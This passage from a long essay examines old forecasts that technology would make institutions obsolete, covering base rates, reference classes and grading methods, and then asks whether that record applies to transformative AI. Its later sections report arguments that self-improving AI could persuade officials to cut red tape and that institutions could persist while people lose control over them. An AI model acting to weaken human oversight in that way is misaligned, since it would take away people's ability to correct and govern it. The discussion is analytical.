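If we search for old forecasts about institutions that still exist, such as schools, states, central banks and churches, we will find only predictions of their end that have not come true. This raises the apparent failure rate, possibly to 100%, however good the forecasters were. Adding the letter post and newspapers reduces this bias only a little, because they have shrunk without disappearing.

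Craft guilds are an obvious omission. People in most European towns once needed a guild's permission to practise a trade. De Vries (2019), in *The European Guilds*, writes that guilds had operated in nearly all of urban Europe for some eight hundred years when French revolutionaries began abolishing them wherever they took power. France abolished its own in 1791, and some in central Europe and Italy lasted past 1850. Guilds have disappeared as compulsory associations with a local monopoly. If their function was to train apprentices, employers and colleges have displaced them.

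Technology probably did not end the guilds. May's manifesto credited printing with reducing their power, but the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie lists no technology among the likely causes of their end. She analysed more than 17,000 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, she points to parliaments that limited how rulers could raise money and reward their friends, towns that competed with each other, and prosperous outsiders who wanted to go into business. Better tax collection and financial markets also gave rulers less reason to sell privileges. She adds that historians still need to work out what brought these changes together.

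The timing supports her, because guilds in England and the Low Countries began to weaken after 1500, more than two centuries before steam-powered factories. Guilds may even have affected technology more than it affected them, since they campaigned against new techniques that threatened their members. In a paper on craft guilds, Ogilvie writes that "industry flourished where guilds decayed". The end of the guilds is therefore a poor example of a technology making a large institution obsolete.

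Workshops that copied books by hand are a much better example. Gutenberg began printing in Mainz in the 1450s, and by 1500 European printers had produced more than ten million books by most estimates. Within a few generations, commercial copying of whole books in western Europe had shrunk to a small luxury trade. Readers still got their books, so the workshops' grade is "displaced". Clerks went on copying contracts and court records by hand for another four centuries, and Jewish scribes still handwrite Torah scrolls. In the Ottoman Empire, copyists supplied nearly all books in Turkish until well into the eighteenth century, although people there had long known about printing.

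But the copyists improve the record of obsolescence forecasts only if somebody forecast their end. The best-known writer on the subject, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius, took the other side. In 1492 he urged monks to keep copying, partly because parchment would outlast printed paper. The copyists count as an institution ended by technology whether or not anyone predicted it, so how often technology ends institutions is a separate question from how often forecasts of their end come true. If many institutions ended without warning, technology could be more dangerous to them than the forecasters' poor record suggests.

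### Forecasts that are still open

Some of the best-known forecasts cannot have failed yet because their deadlines have not passed. Thrun's prediction that only ten institutions would deliver higher education runs until 2062, and Wallace expected religion to take several hundred years to die out. Counting these forecasts as failures now raises the failure rate prematurely.

Leaving out every open forecast causes the opposite error, which overstates accuracy. Suppose ten people in 2000 each forecast that a different institution would end by 2050. If two of the institutions have already ended, those two forecasts are settled and the other eight are open. A grader who drops the eight will report that every settled forecast came true. The safe method is to include a forecast only after its deadline, even if the predicted event happened earlier.

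Undated forecasts, such as Papert's about schools, count as failures or as open depending on who grades them. Even when a forecast has a date, the grader must decide whether the event had to happen on time or only had to happen eventually. Requiring it to happen on time gives a higher failure rate, because forecasts that came true late, such as the decline of American mail, count as failures.

### Repeated ideas and sales pitches

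Several of the failed predictions relied on the same argument. Howard Scott in 1932, *The Triple Revolution* in 1964 and Jeremy Rifkin in 1995 all argued that machines would remove jobs faster than the economy could create them. If that argument had a flaw, all three predictions were bound to fail, and counting them as three independent tests exaggerates how much we have learned from them.

Repetition also raises the failure rate, because people can renew a forecast each time it fails but usually have no reason to repeat it once it comes true, as with the end of the British Yellow Pages. Edison set a new deadline for film when his first one passed. Luu notes that Ray Kurzweil has kept postponing the date at which life expectancy will start growing by more than a year every year.

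Many forecasters, including Edison, Thrun and Dorsey, also had something to sell. Their failures probably make the overall failure rate higher than it would be for disinterested forecasters. But having a product to sell doesn't make a forecast wrong. Gates was nearly right about the decline of the Yellow Pages, though he was selling search advertising when he forecast it.

Even forecasters with nothing to sell often had little reason to be careful. Open Philanthropy found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check them. How much this should count in a modern forecaster's favour depends on whether anyone will check the new forecast.

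### Drawing a base rate from a few cases

Suppose a historian finds 12 old forecasts that each gave an institution twenty years to live, and one came true. The obvious estimate for the next such forecast is 1/12, or about 8%. But with so few cases, the obvious estimate can be badly off, and if none had come true it would be zero, which is far too confident. A common alternative is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century:

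estimated chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n the number of cases. The rule follows from assuming that, before looking at any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. The table applies it to the historian's 12 forecasts and to some variations. All the numbers are illustrative.

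| Evidence | s | n | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 12 forecasts | 1 | 12 | 2/14, about 14% |
| Five forgotten successes added | 6 | 17 | 7/19, about 37% |
| Five forgotten successes and 15 forgotten failures added | 6 | 32 | 7/34, about 21% |
| The original 12 treated as four independent cases | 1/3 | 4 | (1/3 + 1)/6, about 22% |

Adding five forgotten successes raises the estimate from 14% to 37%. This is a reason to be wary of a short list of famous forecasts, which could easily miss five dull successes. The third row shows why searching only for successes would be just as wrong.

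In the last row, treating the 12 forecasts as four independent cases raises the estimate from 14% to 22%, even though the share of successes stays at one in twelve. This happens because the rule starts at 50% when there are no cases, and four cases pull it down less than 12 do. Starting at 50% is hard to defend here, since hardly anyone would give even odds that an institution such as schooling will end within twenty years just because someone predicted it. If the two imaginary cases have a 10% success rate instead, the formula becomes (s + 0.2)/(n + 2), which gives about 8.6% for 12 cases and 8.9% for four. Dependence between forecasts then hardly changes the estimate, though it still leaves the historian less sure of it.

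Even if the predictions were independent of each other, the uncertainty would be large. With one success in 12, and Laplace's starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 3% and 32%.

A 14% chance over twenty years can also be turned into a yearly rate:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^(1/20) ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8% a year

This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for as long as the institution survives, and that a success could come at any time in the twenty years. The first assumption is less plausible. For American mail, a constant rate would have been too high for two decades and too low after that. The assumption matters most when someone extends the rate to a longer period. At the same yearly rate, the chance over fifty years is about 32%, but the historian's twenty-year forecasts provide no evidence about years 21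 to 50.

### The dispute over reference classes

All of this arithmetic takes the 12 cases as given, but somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguished an inside view, which works through the details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which uses the statistics of similar cases. The outside view works very well for some things. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished in the past.

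The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether the method can work for unprecedented events. In an October 2005 discussion of when human-level AI would arrive, Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many of the events happened and how soon. With enough cases, a statistical model could account for other features of each prediction.

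In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected to Hanson's choice of reference class. He argued that if people choose the class after they have the question in mind, the answer they want will influence both the class and the cases they remember. He asked why Hanson had not picked all predictions about technology, or all those by people whose name ends in "N". He considered an outside view legitimate only when the class is obvious, as when an expert can report what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

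In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson applied his approach to four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their timing that another jump was perhaps overdue, and that each doubling of the economy might then take a week to a month. He also warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next case would be an exception. But someone else could group the same prediction with prophecies of a new world, nearly all of which have failed, and conclude that the jump will not happen. People came to call this kind of argument over which past cases to compare "reference class tennis".

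Hanson has used more than one reference class. According to AI Impacts, a research group that later summarised his views, he thought the current AI boom looked like earlier ones and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Comparing booms suggests much less dramatic change than comparing jumps in growth. It also proved to be a poor comparison, since the boom soon outgrew all the earlier ones.

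Yudkowsky's objection applies strongly to obsolescence forecasts. Anyone choosing a reference class today already knows that schools survived and telephone directories did not. Film in schools and electronic money in banking are also much less alike than two essays by the same student. But his standard would rule out a base rate for almost any large social change, leaving forecasters with little except detailed scenarios. Edison, Scott, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg went wrong by relying on such scenarios.

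Hanson is probably right that a loose comparison is better than none, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. But his statistical model would need hundreds of cases, which nobody has collected. Until someone does, it is more honest to give separate rates for several classes of forecast, and the differences between classes matter more than the exact rate for any one. In the better studies, about a third to a half of long-range forecasts about technology in general have come true. The share is lower for forecasts about the effects of technology, and seems to be much lower for forecasts that a large institution would end. It is higher for forecasts that some way of delivering information on paper would shrink, if forecasts that came true late are counted.

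### What a better dataset would need

The nearest thing to a model for such a record is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. The study took as many forecasts as possible from 16 documents, instead of picking out memorable ones. Each forecast had to look at least ten years ahead, be old enough to check, use specific language and come from an identifiable method. The researchers could settle 435 of the 761 forecasts that qualified, and about 35% of those 435 succeeded.

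Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their rigour, and the choice greatly affected the success rate, which was 68% for a set of NASA forecasts based on trends and 16% for a 1964 report based mostly on expert opinion. The unsettled forecasts matter even more, because the true success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all of them failed, to 63%, if all of them succeeded.

A dataset of obsolescence forecasts would need a sampling rule that doesn't depend on hindsight. For example, researchers could take one issue a month of a fixed set of newspapers and trade journals from 1880 to 2000, and record every statement that a technology would end an institution or make it marginal. To find out how often institutions end without a forecast, they would also need a list of institutions from old directories and censuses, which would include those that no longer exist. Before counting the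 forecasts, they would have to group those that borrowed from one another.

Graders have to set their rules before they look at the outcomes. Mullins used a standard glossary for vague words and allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Even so, 78% of the settled forecasts needed some interpretation. Interpretation was also a problem in the study of the Big Three. One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that the graders had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

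Blind grading would make graders less likely to favor Asimov or judge a salesman harshly. One person could rewrite each forecast as a plain claim with a date and remove the forecaster's name. Two others could then grade it separately, without knowing who made it or what the researchers hoped to show. Mullins had a senior analyst check each result, which catches mistakes but is not independent grading. Graders will still know that schools exist, so the wording of each claim should be final before grading starts.

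Such a project would once have cost too much, but language models make it more practical. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model extract and score predictions from an article by Asimov. It found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as they had. The test covered only one short article, and the model is now old. Language models also aren't blind graders, because their training data probably include other people's verdicts on the same famous predictions.

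The dataset would also need a baseline for the forecasters, such as a rule that extends the latest trend or one that always predicts no change, which would be hard to beat on questions of obsolescence.

Researchers can avoid hindsight completely only if they collect predictions now and wait for the outcomes. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he left the original list unedited and added a column of updates, which he planned to do every year. He grades his own predictions, which is a weakness, but he can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

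## Does the record apply to transformative AI?

The record of older forecasts is a reasonable starting point for forecasts about AI and institutions, but it becomes a weaker guide as AI becomes able to do more of an institution's work. Film could show a lesson and email could carry a message, but past cases may not cover an AI system that could teach, set exams and run the school office.

### What people now forecast

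In February 2025 Bill Gates told the television host Jimmy Fallon that great doctors and teachers were rare, but that with AI, "over the next decade, that will become free". SlashGear's *You've Been Warned* quotes him as adding, "Great medical advice, great tutoring." His forecast, which runs to about February 2035, concerns two functions, medical advice and tutoring. Gates did not say there that hospitals or schools would close. Headlines presented his remarks as a forecast about professions, as in ChannelNews' *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Teachers, Doctors In 10 Years*. He had encouraged that reading by saying that people would not be needed "for most things", although he expected them to keep some activities for themselves.

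Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, thinks computers can teach anything but expects schools to survive "because you still need childcare" (Ivanova, 2025, *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans*). Unlike most forecasters, he named the function he expects to keep the institution going. If he is right, a grader would record that schools persisted but human teaching was displaced. Studies of the pandemic closures suggest that childcare is only part of why families want schools, so schools may be safer than his reason implies.

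In November 2025 Elon Musk predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045. He gave no date for his forecast about money. Fortune (2026) quotes his guess that "if you go out long enough", and if AI and robots keep improving, "money will stop being relevant". He repeated that forecast in June 2026, again without a date.

*Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Musk's argument that robots will increase output faster than the money supply grows, so prices will fall until nobody needs currency. But falling prices don't make currency unnecessary. If output rises tenfold while the amount of money and the speed at which people spend it stay the same, prices fall to about a tenth. A $5 coffee then costs 50 cents, and each dollar is worth more. People would also still need a way to decide who gets a house by the sea, because robots can't make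 much more coastline. Musk himself proposes a "universal high income" for people without jobs, which seems to require money.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) argue that AI erodes the transparency, cooperation and accountability that sustain the rule of law, universities and the press, institutions that people still need. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, writes that they attribute the damage to the design of AI systems, so it can occur even when nobody misuses them. A summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their closing warning that without rules to limit AI's spread, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

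That warning is conditional and gives no date. It also differs from an ordinary obsolescence forecast because Hartzog and Silbey do not expect AI to do a court's job well enough to make the court unnecessary. Any collapse would be hard to attribute to AI. Public trust in institutions has fallen in the polls year after year, according to a review of their paper in Jotwell, an online law journal, and much of that fall came before chatbots.

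None of these forecasts has reached its deadline. The nearest to a settled case is a forecast about a profession. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. American hospitals have kept training and hiring radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed, along with three of the four others it had settled by August 2026. One of those three, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, came true at some leading AI companies about a year late. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so its failure rate is weak evidence about more careful forecasters.

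### The case for using the record

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

Their argument depends on separating several stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies then turn it into products. People have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to change, before anyone gets the full benefit. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. In August 2024, for example, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

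Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers could not let self-driving cars learn by crashing, so they spent more than two decades improving them on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing product should change anyone's opinion of their view. The relevant evidence is how much people use AI and what changes as a result. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert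 still described AI as "a rounding error in everyday life". Employment figures also show little overall effect so far, apart from signs of weaker hiring of young workers.

This fits the older cases well. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and Americans took about two decades longer than expected to stop sending bills by post. It also fits *AI as Social Technology* (2026), in which Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to writers who treat advanced AI as a magical solvent that will "dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions" (passage reprinted by beSpacific).

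### The case against using it

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong users. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption, however cautious everyone else is. A hospital may take years to buy and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question right away without asking the hospital. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

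Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a much lower figure, from an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys must have asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctor. Neither found that medicine needed fewer doctors. Still, the AI Futures Project has a good point about how people adopt chatbots, because people stopped using the post in a similar way. A patient can take one question to a chatbot and keep seeing a doctor, just as a household could pay one bill online and keep posting the rest. General medical advice therefore looks more exposed than prescribing, which still requires a licence.

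AI might also take over several of an institution's functions at once. Unlike film, an AI system could in principle teach children, test them and, with a capable robot, supervise them at lunch. If schools survived mainly because earlier machines weren't good enough, their survival is weak evidence about what would happen with a machine that was good enough. Trials of AI tutors have so far had mixed results and have tested only teaching. But some of what protected institutions had nothing to do with the quality of the machines. For example, Americans will owe their taxes in dollars regardless of how capable AI becomes, unless Congress changes the law.

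Earlier technologies also left the existing staff in charge. Teachers decided how to use classroom television, and they mostly used it for what they were already doing, which slowed change. AI that could replace teachers, officials and managers would remove that source of delay. But replacing the staff would not necessarily end the institution. If AI set interest rates under the same law and for the same currency, the central bank would still exist.

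The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task AI still can't do, then train on the recordings. If this works for every task, theahura thinks it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for people. This conclusion seems too quick even for jobs, since some people will want a human priest and the law may require a human judge. Inferring the end of churches and courts from the end of jobs would be a much larger step.

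Another essay with nearly the same title, *AI is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, disputes the choice of reference class. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not continue like those of past technologies. This is correct, but it only shows that a break is possible. The AI Futures Project expects one because it thinks that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, called recursive self-improvement, and become capable enough to overcome most obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

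Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. For example, a new drug still has to go through years of human trials. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that their approach holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from self-improvement.

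The two sides therefore largely agree about which development would most weaken the record as a guide, but they disagree about how close it is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, a test they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The same article describes institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms", so even people who expect slow change do not expect institutions to cope without changing.

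### Too cautious about AI, too bold about institutions

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities, whereas people who predicted the end of schools or money expected too much change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

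Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven open questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast with a very poor Brier score of about 0.86.

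Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI's progress most. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took between six and 18. The forecasts in *AI 2027* were also somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

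The cautious forecasters did well on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A similar split appears in older forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, who described in 2021 how AI would develop up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social ones were, on the whole, wrong even about direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded that they were. Wise found the same pattern in much older American forecasts.

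These two errors are compatible, because institutions change only some time after a capability arrives. Suppose that in 2024 someone expected a capability in 2054 and institutional change 30 years later, in 2084. If the capability arrives in 2026 and the 30-year delay is right, the change comes in 2056. Someone who forgets the delay will expect it in 2027. Todd's evidence is a good reason to expect institutional change sooner, but 18 months of test scores can't show how long the delay will be. The delay may well be shorter than it was for electricity, since people can use AI on phones and computers they already own.

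### One forecast as a chain of probabilities

Suppose someone forecasts that by 2045 fewer than one in ten American children will attend a school. One way to estimate the chance is to list what would have to happen and multiply the probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The numbers in the table are invented.

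| Step | First estimate | Capability certain | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI can teach the curriculum as well as a typical teacher | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B. Most families adopt it for most lessons | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C. Other services can replace all the school's other main functions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D. Law and demand let schools lapse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All four | about 6% | about 7% | about 30% |

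Even if the capability were certain, the estimate would rise by less than one and a half percentage points. A sceptic could therefore be badly wrong about how soon AI could teach and still be right to expect schools to survive. An AI breakthrough changes the estimate a lot only if it is also a reason to raise the later probabilities. It usually is to some extent, since AI that teaches well could probably examine students well too.

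The higher estimate of 30% is five times the first one, although none of the numbers behind it is outlandish. Anyone defending a low figure has to explain why the later steps are unlikely. The base rates worked out earlier from a handful of old forecasts ran from 14% to 37%, which overlaps with this range, but the overlap isn't evidence for either estimate because both sets of numbers are invented.

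Long chains also tend to make events look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, after an example from the American presidential race. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump's nomination doesn't by itself prove that the estimate was unreasonable, but Silver later acknowledged that it hadn't come from a statistical model.

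When people multiply the probabilities of each step in a forecast, several errors make the result too low. People dislike giving probabilities close to 1, so every extra step lowers the result, and ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. They also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. For example, a 30% chance that law and demand allow schools to disappear may sound right today, but it may be too low for a world in which most children already learn from AI and there are good substitutes for everything else schools provide. Voters in that world might resent paying for school buildings.

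The chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. If schools have a 3% chance of ending in some other way when the chain fails, the first estimate rises from 5.8% to 0.058 + 0.942 × 0.03, or about 8.6%. An estimate can also be too high if the forecaster has left out a necessary step. A sensible check is to write down an overall probability before multiplying. If the two numbers are far apart, at least one of the judgements needs more thought.

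### Institutions that survive but stop serving people

This arithmetic is about whether an institution ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a future in which institutions survive but people lose influence over them.

They argue that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need staff and customers. If AI does most of the work, the fighting and the administration, those reasons weaken. This can happen without anyone planning it or seizing power, because a ministry saves money by handing decisions to AI and a company that refuses to do the same loses to competitors.

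Kulveit and colleagues also expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money from AI can press for laws that favour it, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies will probably listen. By the time most people object, they may have little left to bargain with.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough parallel. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens are often less responsive to them. Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on people's work is only one of the things that keep a government responsive. The argument is also still theoretical, and it holds only if AI is cheaper than people at nearly everything. Voters who see the problem coming still have the legal power to act, at least for now.

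The four outcome grades would not capture this kind of failure. In 2060 a country could hold elections, collect taxes and run courts much as it does today, and a grader would have to mark the state as persisted even if no vote ever changed what the government's AI systems did. The past survival of states and schools offers little reassurance, because it shows only that they lasted at a time when they could not function without people.

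A grader could also check whether people can still change what an institution does. For a state, the grader could record how often officials or courts overturn an AI system's decisions, and whether policy shifts after an election. The share of tax revenue that comes from labour would be another useful sign. Taxes on labour helped push rich countries' average tax take to a record in 2024, so those governments still depend heavily on people with jobs. If labour's share collapsed while total revenue held up, there would be reason to worry long before any institution disappeared.

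### How to write a forecast that someone can grade

Most of the current forecasts are too vague to grade. "Great tutoring" has no threshold, "relevant" could mean almost anything, and "institutional dissolution" has no date. A usable forecast about schools might read: "There is a 5% probability that by 31 December 2035, fewer than 80% of American children aged 6 to 14 will attend a school in person at least three days a week, according to a federal household survey." It specifies the people, place, threshold, source and date, and avoids the word "obsolete".

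A conditional forecast needs a probability for each case. Suppose a forecaster gives the prediction a 10% chance if three large randomised trials find by 2030 that AI tutors match schoolteachers, and a 3% chance if they don't. If the forecaster puts the chance of that finding at 30%, the overall probability should be 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.03, or 5.1%. A forecaster who had published an overall figure of 20% would know that at least one of the numbers was wrong.

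A precise question can still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about when machines will reach "parity" with human intelligence, which the site defines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but a machine that passes exams might not replace anyone at work. School attendance alone would not show who does the teaching or whether parents still have a say, so the forecaster should add separate questions on both.

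The forecaster also has to decide in advance how to combine the answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% came from averaging over categories of prediction. When they gave each prediction equal weight instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They published all the figures and explained which they preferred, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have chosen the most flattering one after seeing the results. For the same reason, someone other than the forecaster should grade the predictions, and the original text should stay online unedited until the deadline has passed.
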